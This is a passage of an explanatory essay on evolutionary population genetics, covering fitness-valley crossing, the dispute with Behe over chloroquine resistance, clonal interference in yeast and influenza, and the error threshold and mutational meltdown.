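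If the first mutation reduces fitness by a fraction d, selection cuts off its long-lived lineages. It keeps a lineage from growing much beyond 1/d members, and on average the lineage makes only about 1/d copies of the mutation before it disappears, or 100 copies if d is 1%. But a d much smaller than √(u₂p) makes no difference, even in a population so large that selection would certainly remove the mutation eventually, because the double mutant appears before selection has had time to act.

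The size that a successful neutral lineage must reach, 1/√(u₂p), is also the boundary between small and large populations. If N is well below it, the lineage takes over the whole population first. The table gives average waits in generations when every mutation has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and p is 0.2. By Haldane's rule, this p corresponds to an advantage of roughly 10%. With these values, the boundary is about 70,000 for a neutral intermediate and about 1,300 for one with a 1% cost.

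| Population size | One useful mutation | Two mutations, neutral intermediate | Two mutations, intermediate costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 500,000 | 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹² |
| 10⁶ | 5,000 | 7 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁹ | 5 | about 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ |

The first mutation fixes before the second arises only in the smallest population with a neutral intermediate. All the other two-mutation entries involve tunneling. The formula for a neutral intermediate gives 7 × 10⁴ generations at a population of a billion, but this is an underestimate because it leaves out the time a lineage takes to grow. In so large a population, a new carrier arises every generation, so that time is no longer a small part of the wait. Adding it gives 1.2 × 10⁵ generations, and a separate approximation for very large populations gives 9 × 10⁴. Weissman and colleagues' predictions differed from their simulation results by about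 30% at this boundary and were close elsewhere.

If both mutations had to occur in one act of copying, a population of a billion would wait five billion generations. Tunneling is about 50,000 times faster if the intermediate is neutral, and 100 times faster if the intermediate reduces fitness by 1%.

### Longer routes and alternative routes

The same reasoning extends to a trait that needs K mutations. A carrier of the first mutation now succeeds by producing a carrier of the second that will itself succeed, so the chance of success for the later carrier takes the place of p. For three mutations with neutral intermediates,

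q = √(u₂√(u₃p)).

With the table's values, q falls from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for two mutations to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for three. The third mutation makes success only about 120 times less likely, although that mutation has a probability of one in a billion. In a population of 100 million, the wait rises from about 700,000 generations to about 80 million. Harmful intermediates lengthen the wait far more, because each extra step multiplies the chance of success by u/d. If each intermediate lowers fitness by 1%, that factor is one in ten million, and the wait in the same population rises from 5 × 10⁸ generations to 5 × 10¹⁵.

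Durrett, Schmidt and Schweinsberg (2009), in *A Waiting Time Problem Arising from the Study of Multi-Stage Carcinogenesis*, proved the neutral result for any number of mutations. They were studying cancer, since a colon cell may need several mutations before it grows out of control. In their example, a population of 100,000 cells acquires three mutations with probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The third typically appears once some lineage with two mutations has reached about 100 cells. For that to happen, a lineage with one mutation must reach about 3,000 cells and produce many short-lived lineages with two. The process takes on the order of 30,000 generations.

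With the table's values, tunneling through all three steps requires a population well above 8 million, and every intermediate must be very close to neutral. Smaller populations have to fix one or more of the intermediates by drift, which takes about 1/u generations for each.

In these formulas, the final benefit also has little effect on the wait when the early steps are neutral. Making p a hundred times larger shortens a two-step wait tenfold and a three-step wait only about threefold. In a small population, it barely changes the wait. A convergent trait that depends on several changes that are useless alone therefore won't evolve much sooner just because it is very useful.

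The calculations so far assume that the mutations occur in a fixed order. If five mutations can occur in any order, there are 120 possible routes, but the speedup can be much less than 120-fold. For small populations with neutral intermediates, the formulas in *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2009) give a wait of about 4/u generations for a fixed order and 1.3/u for any order. For large populations, the formulas of Weissman and colleagues imply that free ordering makes the crossing 14 times faster when the intermediates are neutral, and the full 120 times faster when they all reduce fitness enough.

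If a neutral first mutation can be followed by any of M equally good second mutations, the population finds one of them √M times faster than if there were only one, because the lineage carrying the first mutation doesn't need to grow as large. If the first mutation is harmful, the population finds one M times faster. For routes that share no steps, the total rate is the sum of their individual rates.

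### Fruit flies and humans

Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, applied the theory to the DNA that controls genes. Proteins switch many genes on or off by attaching to short DNA sequences called binding sites. They asked how long a population would take to swap one binding site for another, with one mutation damaging an existing ten-letter site and a second completing a new site that was one letter short. The first mutation could change any of the ten letters, but the second had to be one exact change, so their probabilities were 10⁻⁷ and 3.3 × 10⁻⁹.

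For fruit flies, with an effective population size of 2.5 million and ten generations a year, the first double mutant appears after about 3,500 years. Simulations of a scaled-down population suggested the wait is a quarter longer. The wait for a double mutant that spreads through the population is about 400,000 years if it has a fitness advantage of one in 10,000, and about 9 million years if it has none. If the first mutation lowers fitness by one in 10,000, these times roughly double. Durrett and Schmidt consider this consistent with the rapid turnover of binding sites that biologists have observed among fruit fly species.

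For humans, they assumed an effective population size of 10,000 and 25 years per generation. The formula gave 216 million years for the first double mutant to appear. Humans are at the boundary between small and large populations, where the formula is inaccurate, and simulations with the exact human values gave 162 million years. Humans and chimpanzees separated only six or seven million years ago. They had earlier calculated that a single mutation creating a new binding site takes about 60,000 years in humans, so needing two specific mutations makes the wait more than 2,000 times longer.

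These calculations treat the population as well mixed and constant in size. Real populations are often divided into partly separate groups, and a harmless or mildly harmful mutation can take over a small group by drift far more easily than a whole species. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that this division can speed up valley crossing, because migrants from the first group to cross can spread the beneficial combination of mutations to the others. The speedup is large only if the groups are small enough for the intermediate mutation to take over one of them.

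### The dispute over chloroquine resistance

Durrett and Schmidt were also arguing against Michael Behe, a biochemist and advocate of intelligent design. In *The Edge of Evolution* (2007), Behe argued that blind mutation can rarely supply traits that need even two coordinated changes. His main example was the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*, which resists the drug chloroquine through changes to a transport protein called PfCRT. Resistant strains almost always have changes at two positions in the protein, 76 and 220. Behe put the odds of resistance at 1 in 10²⁰ per parasite and inferred that humans would wait a hundred million times ten million years for a comparable pair of mutations.

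The figure of 1 in 10²⁰ came from a 2004 review by the malaria researcher Nicholas White, who inferred it from a rough count of parasites and the fact that resistance had arisen fewer than ten times in fifty years. *2 + 2 = 17, for certain values of 2* (2014) quotes the biologist Nick Matzke, who calls the number an informal, offhand estimate. It depends heavily on the assumed number of parasites. If a billion people each carried a trillion parasites that multiplied every two days for fifty years, the odds would be closer to 1 in 10²⁴, but most infected people carry far fewer.

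Durrett and Schmidt objected that Behe's estimated wait for humans was about five million times longer than theirs, and that he had ignored the difference in mutation rates between humans and the parasite. Behe had also claimed that 5,000 mammal species, each with a million members breeding yearly for 200 million years, would together have a 1% chance of producing one such pair of mutations. With mutation probabilities of 10⁻⁹, Durrett and Schmidt's formula gives one specified pair every 31.6 million generations in each species, or about six per species over the 200 million years.

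Behe (2009), in *Best of Behe*, replied that his figure rested on observation and theirs on a model. This is a fair point about malaria. With the mutation rates in the table and a neutral intermediate, the tunneling formula gives a chance of about 1 in 7 × 10¹³ per new parasite of producing a successful double mutant. If the intermediate reduces fitness by 10%, the chance is 1 in 5 × 10¹⁷, which is still 200 times higher than White's figure. The formula also leaves out factors that make resistance rarer in practice. An infection may end before the second mutation arises, and few parasites pass through a mosquito to the next person. White also counted only resistance that spread widely enough for doctors to notice.

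But the observation doesn't support the extrapolation to mammals. When the intermediate is harmful, the rate depends on the product of the two mutation rates, so a species with ten times the parasite's mutation rate per generation would acquire a similar pair a hundred times as often per birth. The rarity of one trait in one parasite is also little evidence of how many other two-step traits other species could acquire.

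Both sides later claimed support from a study by Summers and colleagues (2014). *Diverse mutational pathways converge on saturable chloroquine transport* tested more than 100 versions of PfCRT in frog eggs and measured how much chloroquine each carried. No single mutation was enough for transport, but two gave weak transport and as few as four gave full activity. Resistant strains from different parts of the world carried between four and ten. Several routes led to resistance, in two main groups, but along each route the mutations had to occur in a particular order to avoid a loss of activity.

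*So, Michael Behe Was Right After All* (Luskin, 2014) concluded that Behe's critics had been wrong to think that each mutation could bring its own benefit. The experiment favours Behe on the first step, which required two mutations before there was any benefit. *taking behe challenge* (2014), by a blogger critical of Behe, does not dispute that resistance is rare because it needs several mutations. But the two mutations in the first step need not occur at the same moment, since in tunneling the first persists until the second occurs. Each later mutation could then be beneficial on its own by improving a transporter that already worked a little.

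The biologist Kenneth Miller had earlier raised another valid objection, in a review partly reproduced in *quote mined by casey luskin* (2014). Some resistant strains lack the change at position 220, so Behe had calculated the odds of one exact outcome when several would have produced resistance.

### Does a long wait for one target matter?

The geneticist John Sanford and colleagues put the sceptics' case most fully in 2015, in *The waiting time problem in a model hominin population*. They argued that, by the figures in papers by Behe's critics, two specific, interdependent mutations would take more than 100 million years to arise in a population of 10,000 early humans. This argument did not rely on Behe's arithmetic, which they granted might have problems. When they simulated such a population themselves, a specific string of two DNA letters took 84 million years on average to become established,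 and a string of five took two billion. Larger populations, higher mutation rates and stronger benefits all shortened the wait, but not enough within what they considered realistic limits. On these figures, human evolution had too little time to establish even one such string, let alone the many it might have required.

The calculations are broadly sound for the question they address. In a small population with low mutation rates, a particular combination of useless mutations does take that long. Their weakness as an argument against evolution is that they specify the combination in advance. Evolution only had to produce something that worked, and the chance of this depends on how many things would have worked.

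The time a new binding site takes to arise depends heavily on how closely it must match its target sequence. Durrett and Schmidt, in *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (2007), calculated how long an eight-letter sequence would take to arise in a 1,000-letter stretch of human DNA. The average was 650 million years if the match had to be exact and the stretch contained no near match at the start, but about 60,000 years if seven correct letters were enough, as they often are for real proteins. The region that controls a human gene can also be far longer than 1,000 letters, and a million letters of random DNA would already contain, on average, about 16 exact copies of any eight-letter sequence.

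The same applies to pairs of mutations. If 1,000 different pairs would each have been useful in humans, the wait falls from 162 million years for one particular pair to 162,000 years for the first of them. Mutations for different traits can also arise during the same period, so the waits overlap instead of adding up.

This reply depends on how many alternatives exist, and nobody knows that number for most traits. Weissman and colleagues write that very little is known about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature, including what fraction of double or triple mutations would be useful. A sceptic can fairly answer that a complex trait may have few workable forms. Detailed reconstructions help in individual cases, as when Joe Thornton's group rebuilt ancient versions of a hormone receptor and traced the mutations that changed its function. In *The Blind Locksmith Continued*, Thornton criticises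 Behe for overlooking neutral pathways and adds that populations can sometimes also cross through mildly harmful intermediates in reasonable time. Such reconstructions show that a route existed for one trait, but they cannot be used to estimate how many traits have one.

### When recombination helps and when it prevents crossing

In an asexual population, both mutations must arise in the same line of descent. Sexual reproduction, and gene exchange in some microbes, can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals. This process, called *recombination*, can just as easily separate two mutations that are already together. When a rare double mutant mates, its partner almost certainly carries neither mutation, so many of the offspring inherit only one.

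Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that the effect of recombination depends on its rate r relative to the double mutant's advantage s. Here r is the chance that a parent's offspring receive a new combination of the two genes. If r is below s, the double mutant multiplies faster than mating breaks it up, and recombination shortens the wait or leaves it unchanged. The wait is shortest when r is about half of s. If r is well above s, mating breaks up the combination before it can spread.

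In one of the simulated cases, a population of 100 million had a mutation rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Single mutants were 0.005% less fit, and the double mutant had a 5% advantage. At the best rate of recombination, the population crossed the valley about 20 times faster than an asexual one, but at rates just above s, crossing took about 200 times longer than in an asexual population. With a population of 100,000 and nearly neutral intermediates, recombination changed the wait by a factor of only about two.

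The harm becomes extreme in deep valleys. When recombination is frequent, double mutants can spread only if both single mutations have already drifted to a substantial frequency against selection, which is less likely in a larger population. The natural logarithm of the wait in generations is then roughly Nd²/s. For a population (N) of a billion, with single mutations that each reduce fitness by 1% (d) and a double mutant with a 20% advantage (s), this is 500,000, so the wait has more than 200,000 digits. An asexual population would cross the same valley in about 50 million generations. A large population size is therefore a disadvantage when a freely recombining population faces a deep valley, although it helps in almost all other cases. The problem is much smaller for two mutations within one gene, because recombination seldom separates neighbouring stretches of DNA.

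### The nearest peak or a higher one

A population at the edge of a fitness valley usually has other options, and some single mutation may offer a small immediate gain. If that mutation spreads, it may close off the route to something better. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled the competition between a single mutation that gives an immediate advantage and a pair of mutations that gives a larger advantage but has a neutral or harmful intermediate. Only one of the two genotypes can take over.

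Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the immediate gain. In very small populations, drift is so strong that a neutral or mildly harmful intermediate fixes almost as easily as a useful mutation, so the pair of mutations has a fair chance of evolving. As the population grows, a useful mutation's chance of fixing stays at about 2s, while the intermediate's falls towards zero. In still larger populations, tunneling becomes important. A useful mutation takes many generations to spread, and in that time a very large population can produce the double mutant, which then overtakes it.

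Suppose that all mutation rates are 10⁻⁹, the single mutation gives a 5% fitness advantage and the pair gives 10%. By their formula, a population needs about 6 × 10¹³ members for an even chance of reaching the higher peak if the intermediate is neutral, and about 10¹⁴ if it reduces fitness by 1%. The single mutation spreads within a few hundred generations, so neutral lineages have far too little time to grow large enough for quick tunneling.

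Jain and Krug (2007), in *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, give a rule of thumb for strong selection. In each generation, a population of size N with mutation rate u produces mutants up to about ln N/|ln u| steps away. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁹, a population of a billion reaches one step, and reaching two would require a population of 10¹⁸. A population with no fitter genotype within reach stays on its local peak until it escapes by tunneling or a rare double mutation.

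There are far more possible pairs of mutations than single ones, so if even a small fraction of pairs are useful, there may be enough routes across valleys that a population sometimes crosses one before it finds a useful single mutation. Weissman and colleagues think this is plausible, especially for a population that has already used up its easy gains, and cite an analysis of the influenza virus in which paired changes seem to have driven adaptation.

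### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

After about 31,500 generations, bacteria that could use citrate appeared in one of Lenski's twelve flasks. The trait could have come from a single extremely rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, or from a more ordinary mutation that worked only after others had occurred. The researchers could test these explanations by restarting the population's evolution from different points in its history, because they had frozen samples every 500 generations.

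Blount, Borland and Lenski reported the results in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008). If a single rare mutation were responsible, restarts from early and late samples should have succeeded equally often. In the first of three experiments, they ran 72 new populations for up to 3,700 generations, and four evolved citrate use. In the other two, they grew many cultures on media where only citrate-users could keep growing, and found the trait in five of 340 cultures and eight of 2,800. All 17 successes started from cells from generation 20,000 or later. They found no citrate-users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations.

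At least one mutation that made the trait easier to evolve had therefore occurred by generation 20,000. Even after that, the step to citrate use occurred only about once in a trillion cell divisions. At that rate, one of Lenski's flasks would produce such a mutant roughly once in 13,000 generations, and most of these mutants would not survive the next transfer.

This is good evidence that the order of events mattered, but citrate use is not a clear example of valley crossing. Leon and colleagues later found that the key mutation would probably have helped the ancestor slightly, so the population may not have needed to pass through a harmful stage. Growth conditions also affected how long citrate use took to evolve. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, grew *E. coli* where citrate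 was almost the only food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. Even poor citrate use helps a cell a great deal under those conditions, but it helps little in a flask that receives fresh glucose every day.

### Stepping stones in digital organisms

Biologists can rarely follow every mutation in a living population, so some study valley crossing in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Programs that perform logical operations get more processing time and copy themselves faster. In 2003, Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study EQU, the most complex operation it rewards, which checks whether two strings of bits match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations of 3,600 programs each when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded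 only EQU.

They also traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. Of the 111 mutations that led to EQU, 18 were harmful when they occurred. One of these cut fitness by about half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

A single lineage cannot show whether such steps matter in general, since the population might have reached the same result without them. Covert, Lenski and colleagues tested this in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013). In some Avida populations, the software checked each new mutation and blocked those that reduced fitness. In the long run, these populations reached significantly lower fitness than controls in which harmful mutations were allowed, because some harmful mutations were the first step across valleys that the protected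 populations could not cross. The controls' advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially, but it remained when they added recombination. Populations without neutral mutations partly made up for the loss through pairs of mutations in which the second compensated for a harmful first.

The experiment shows that populations can regularly cross fitness valleys under conditions that favour crossing. In the 2003 setup, an error occurred in one of every 400 instructions copied, and there were 26 possible instructions, so any particular substitution had a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, if the double mutant was certain to succeed, the tunneling formula predicts that 3,600 programs would take about 14,000 generations to cross a valley that halves fitness. At the rate of 10⁻⁹ in the earlier table, the same population would need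 about 10¹⁴ generations.

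## Clonal interference and the diminishing return on population size

The formulas for waiting times assume that only one useful mutation spreads at a time, which is rarely true in a large asexual population. While one spreads, others appear in individuals that lack it, and without recombination no descendant can inherit mutations from two separate lineages. The competition between these lineages is called *clonal interference*. Usually one lineage eventually takes over, and the useful mutations that arose in the others disappear.

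Drift eliminates useful mutations only while they are rare, up to about 1/s carriers, where s is the mutation's selective advantage. For a 1% advantage, that is about 100 carriers. Clonal interference can eliminate a mutation that millions of individuals carry, and it gets worse as the population grows because a larger population produces more competing useful mutations.

### When sweeps overlap

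Interference becomes important once new useful mutations establish faster than one sweep can finish. Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, put the boundary at

NU > 1/ln(Ns),

where U is now the combined rate of all useful mutations, not the rate of one particular change. This is four times the earlier threshold, because in their model a mutant's chance of establishment is s instead of 2s, and a sweep counts as over once the mutation is common, which takes about half as long as full fixation.

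R. A. Fisher and Hermann Muller described this competition in the early 1930s as a possible reason for sex. Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski modeled it mathematically in 1998, allowing useful mutations to differ in strength. Suppose a mutation with a 2% advantage is spreading, and one with a 5% advantage arises in a cell that lacks it. The stronger mutation overtakes the weaker one, which vanishes along with the ancestral type. In their model, a mutation's chance of fixation is its chance of surviving drift multiplied by e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of stronger rivals that establish themselves while it spreads. If λ is 3, only about one in twenty of the mutations that survive drift fixes. Larger populations have a higher λ, so the mutations that fix in them tend to have larger effects.

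The model leaves out further useful mutations that arise in a lineage while it is still spreading. A lineage with two modest improvements can outcompete one with a single large improvement. Desai and Fisher argue that whenever interference matters, these multiple mutations usually matter at least as much.

### The speed of adaptation

Desai and Fisher gave every useful mutation the same advantage, s, to isolate the effect of multiple mutations. Individuals in the population then carry different numbers of useful mutations, and the fittest have q more than the average. Two processes determine how fast this distribution moves.

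A newly established leading group starts at about 1/(qs) individuals and must grow until it makes up much of the population. Its growth rate starts at qs and falls towards zero as the average catches up, so this takes about 2 ln(Nqs)/(qs) generations. Average fitness rises by qs in that time.

The other is the arrival of new leaders. The group that produces them has a lead of q − 1 mutations, so it grows at a rate of (q − 1)s, and it takes about ln(s/U)/((q − 1)s) generations to produce the next successful mutant. Each such mutant moves the front forward by s. In a steady state the front and the average must advance at the same speed, which makes q about 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U). The speed of adaptation, meaning the rise in average fitness per generation, is then

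v ≈ s² [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / ln²(s/U).

The factor s² appears because a larger advantage makes each step bigger and also makes lineages grow faster. The term ln(Ns) reflects how long a new lineage takes to fill the population. This takes longer in a larger population, which gives the leaders time to get further ahead. The term ln(s/U) reflects the wait for the next mutation among the leaders. It is squared in the denominator because a long wait delays each step and keeps the lead small. It is also subtracted because new leaders arise from a group one mutation behind them.

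The formula applies to an asexual population of constant size in which Ns is large, U is much smaller than s, and q is above about 2. It assumes that useful mutations do not run out, that their effects add up, and that neither the environment nor the mix of competitors changes which mutations are useful. It also leaves out harmful mutations.

With s = 0.01 and U = 10⁻⁵, interference begins to matter at a population of about 20,000. The table shows how many 1% improvements accumulate in 10,000 generations. The middle column assumes that every mutation that survives drift goes on to fix, as in the mutation-limited formula v = NUs². For the two smallest populations, the last column uses Desai and Fisher's formula for the transition between the regimes, v ≈ s²/(ln(Ns) + 1/(NU)).

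| Population size | Improvements without interference | Improvements with interference |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁴ | 10 | 7 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 24 |
| 10⁹ | 1 million | 53 |
| 10¹² | 1 billion | 82 |

Increasing the population from a million individuals to a trillion makes adaptation only 3.4 times as fast, whereas the mutation-limited formula predicts a millionfold increase. In a population of a million, doubling the advantage of each mutation from 1% to 2% would have a slightly larger effect, making adaptation 3.5 times as fast. The mutation rate also matters more than population size: starting from a million individuals, a tenfold larger population adapts 1.4 times as fast, while a tenfold higher rate of useful mutations makes adaptation 2.7 times as fast.

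In *Diminishing returns from mutation supply rate in asexual populations* (1999), Arjan de Visser and colleagues tested the general prediction by varying population size and mutation rate in *E. coli*. A higher mutation rate sped up adaptation only in populations that were small or already well adapted to their conditions, where useful mutations were scarce.

### Tracking the losers

Most losing lineages never become common enough for ordinary genome sequencing to detect. To detect them, Levy, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking*, inserted random 20-letter DNA barcodes into yeast cells, labelling about 500,000 lineages. They grew the yeast for 168 generations with little glucose, keeping about 70 million cells at each transfer, and counted the barcodes along the way. A lineage that grew faster than chance could explain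 must have gained a useful mutation.

In one of two replicate populations, about 25,000 useful mutations became established before generation 112. By then, about 100 of them, each with an advantage of more than 10%, were driving the rise in average fitness. Whole-genome sequencing, which detects mutations carried by more than about 1% of cells, would have found only around 15 of the lineages with useful mutations.

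At the mutation rates that Levy and colleagues estimated, the population produced about 3,500 useful mutants per generation, far above the threshold of about 0.07 for clonal interference. About 20,000 of the established mutations had advantages of 2% to 5%, and these produced most of the early gains. Rarer mutations with advantages around 10% then displaced them. A weak mutation that arose late had almost no chance, because the population's average fitness exceeded that of its carriers before it could establish itself.

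Each mutation occurred by chance, but there were so many that average fitness rose almost identically in the two replicates for the first 80 generations. The replicates then diverged because the rare, strong mutations had become established at different times.

This experiment is better evidence for Gerrish and Lenski's model than for the formula, because it ended before double mutants, which affected at most 0.2% of the useful lineages, became important. Nguyen Ba, Cvijović and colleagues (2019), in *High-resolution lineage tracking reveals traveling wave of adaptation in laboratory yeast*, ran two populations for 1,000 generations and added about 50,000 new barcodes every 100 generations to follow lineages within lineages. Fitness differences widened at first and then levelled off while the average kept rising, as the theory predicts. Even a very fit lineage lost if it acquired no further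 useful mutations.

But the experiment also contradicted existing models' assumption that a population's future ancestors are always among its fittest members. In both yeast populations, lineages that had fallen behind regularly acquired a strong mutation and overtook the leaders. In one case, a much less fit lineage acquired two strong mutations and beat a lineage that seemed to be winning, a result the researchers confirmed by replaying the competition. The formula cannot capture such reversals because it treats all mutations as the same size. It is therefore best used as a guide to how speed scales with population size, not as a forecast for a particular culture.

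Interference also persists over much longer periods. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced mixed samples from all twelve of Lenski's *E. coli* populations every 500 generations. Several useful variants were still competing within each population late in the experiment, although fitness was rising more slowly. In most populations the bacteria had also split into lineages that coexisted for long periods and went on adapting separately. Lineages that live in slightly different ways can avoid driving each other out, so interference does not always end with a single winner. It is unclear how often this happens. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (2021), a study of 205 populations, also found widespread interference and slowing fitness gains, but raised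 doubts about whether stable coexistence is common.

### Influenza

The best-documented case of clonal interference outside the laboratory is H3N2 influenza, which must keep changing to escape human immunity. *Clonal Interference in the Evolution of Influenza* (Strelkowa and Lässig, 2012) analysed 1,971 strains from 1969 to 2007. The study followed mutations in the gene for haemagglutinin, a surface protein that antibodies attack, and used mutations that leave the protein unchanged as a neutral baseline.

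Mutations that altered the antibody-binding sites were 2.3 times as likely to fix as neutral ones, which implies that at least 45 of the 80 that fixed were useful. Each took about 2.9 years to spread, so on average at least three were spreading at once.

Another 38 mutations at these sites reached 70% of strains and then disappeared. Drift is a poor explanation, because in Strelkowa and Lässig's fitted model it dominates only mutations carried by fewer than 1% of strains. They estimate that at least 18 of the 38 were useful, although they subtracted one minimum from another to get this figure, which doesn't strictly give a minimum. Their direct comparison of the lost mutations with neutral ones that had disappeared also suggests that about half were useful. These patterns appeared in a simulation with frequent useful mutations but not in one with rare, separate sweeps.

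*Components of Selection in the Evolution of the Influenza Virus* (Illingworth and Mustonen, 2012) reached a compatible result with a different method. In sequences collected since 1996, a mutation's progress depended more on the other mutations in the same gene than on its own benefit.

According to *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), the best predictor of whether a mutation will fix is its current frequency, as would be expected without selection. Competition between linked mutations could obscure selection in this way, but fixation was still easier to predict in simulations of adapting populations than in the real virus. Interference probably occurs in influenza, but models of steady adaptation like Desai and Fisher's do not describe the virus well.

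### How recombination reduces the waste

Recombination can bring beneficial mutations from different lineages together in one individual, so they no longer have to compete. It can also separate them again, but this does much less harm than in a fitness valley, because here each mutation is useful alone.

*Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012) estimates how much of the loss recombination prevents. Let Λ₀ be the number of useful mutations per generation that would fix without interference, and let R be the average number of crossovers, the points in an offspring's genome where one parent's DNA gives way to the other's. The number that actually fix is roughly

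Λ = Λ₀ / (1 + 2Λ₀/R).

This model uses Haldane's 2s for the chance of establishment, so without interference the population of a million in the table would fix 2,000 improvements in 10,000 generations. With ten crossovers per offspring, it fixes about 1,900, compared with 24 in the asexual population. But as the supply of mutations grows, the predicted rate levels off at R/2 fixations per generation, and in simulations the rate rose only very slowly beyond that. With ten crossovers, a population of a trillion would fix about 50,000 improvements in 10,000 generations. That is about 600 times as many as its asexual counterpart, but without interference it would fix two billion.

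Partial mixing leaves some of the interference in place. Influenza's genome has eight separate segments, and two viruses that infect the same cell can swap them. A good haemagglutinin gene can end up alongside a good version of another gene. But Strelkowa and Lässig found no significant recombination within the part of the haemagglutinin gene that carries the antibody-binding sites, so improvements there still compete. Other ways of combining separate lineages, such as gene transfer between bacteria and perhaps the merging of AI models, could also reduce interference.

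### What the number of copies measures

In a large clonal population, nearly all individuals belong to lineages that will die out, so nearly all useful mutations are lost with them. A leading group is likely to produce its next successful mutant once it has grown to about 1/U individuals. With the values in the table, that is 100,000, whether the population is a million or a trillion. In a population of a trillion, one individual in ten million is therefore enough to supply the next step. Counting the rest as equally productive greatly overstates how fast the population can improve.

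Population size still affects whether a rare mutation occurs at all, and a rare mutation may be much better than the common ones. According to Levy and colleagues, the mutations that drive adaptation at a given time are those with the highest value of st + ln μ, where s is a mutation's advantage, μ is the rate at which mutations with that advantage occur, and t is the number of generations. By this rule, mutations with a 10% advantage overtake mutations with a 5% advantage that are a thousand times more common after about 140 generations, provided the population is large enough to produce the rarer ones. The formula for the speed of adaptation does not include this benefit of a larger population.

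A trait with a 1% advantage fares worse than one with a larger advantage, because it takes about 900 generations to become common in a population of a million. If stronger rivals establish every 200 generations on average, about 4.6 are expected in that time (λ ≈ 4.6), and a mutant that survives drift has about a 1% chance of fixing on its own merits. In a population of ten million, both the trait and its rivals arise ten times as often. λ rises to about 58, which leaves the trait almost no chance unless it arises in a lineage that is already winning.

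## Limits set by harmful mutations and by the information selection can gain

In Desai and Fisher's formula, a higher rate of useful mutations speeds up adaptation, but the formula leaves out harmful mutations, which far outnumber useful ones in most organisms. Less accurate copying produces more of both, and beyond some error rate, harmful mutations build up faster than selection can remove them. Selection is also limited because a population can survive only so many deaths per generation. Researchers have tried for decades to calculate how much adaptation those deaths can produce.

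### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit the length of a genome that selection can keep intact. Suppose the fittest sequence has L bases, each of which has a probability u of changing when the sequence is copied, and it leaves σ times as many copies as its rivals do on average. The chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). The sequence persists only if its error-free copies keep pace with its rivals, which means that σe^(−uL) must be greater than 1, or

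L < ln σ / u.

This limit is the *error threshold*. With a twofold advantage and one error per 10,000 bases, it is about 6,900 bases. A tenfold advantage would raise it only to 23,000, but copying ten times as accurately would raise it to 69,000. Watkins derives the twofold case differently in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. If more than half of all copies are free of errors, a breeder who discards the worse half of every generation can keep the whole population identical.

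The limit creates a puzzle about the origin of life. The first replicators presumably had no enzymes to correct their errors. If they miscopied one base in 100, the limit would have been about 69 bases, far too few to encode such an enzyme.

A population beyond the threshold need not die out. In Eigen's model its size stays constant, but the fittest sequence disappears and the population spreads over many related sequences. The formula treats every error as harmful, so bases that can change without effect do not count towards L.

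### Mutational meltdown

In 1993, Michael Lynch and colleagues described a different process, *mutational meltdown*, for small asexual populations. In the standard model, each genome gains an average of U harmful mutations per generation, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s. Individuals with no harmful mutations then make up a fraction e^(−U/s) of the population. If U is 0.1 and s is 2%, that fraction is 0.7%, or about seven individuals in a population of 1,000.

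Chance soon eliminates all seven individuals that carry no harmful mutations. Without recombination, only a rare reverse mutation could recreate their genotype, so the best remaining individuals carry one harmful mutation each. In time they disappear too. If a parent with no harmful mutations can raise two surviving offspring, then after about 30 such losses the average parent no longer replaces itself and the population begins to shrink. Drift is stronger in a smaller population, so each further loss comes sooner, until the population goes extinct. A population of a million would have about 6,700 individuals free of harmful mutations, and chance would take an extremely long time to eliminate them all.

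The error threshold exists even in an infinite population, whereas meltdown occurs only in small populations and can occur at mutation rates low enough for an infinite population to keep its best genotype forever. A larger population or some recombination can prevent meltdown, but a larger population does not change the error threshold. Neither argument depends on DNA, so both could apply to text that language models repeatedly copy and rewrite.

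### Why mutation rates stay low, and why they sometimes rise

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists three relevant influences. Harmful mutations favour more accurate copying, useful mutations favour less accurate copying, and accuracy takes time and energy.

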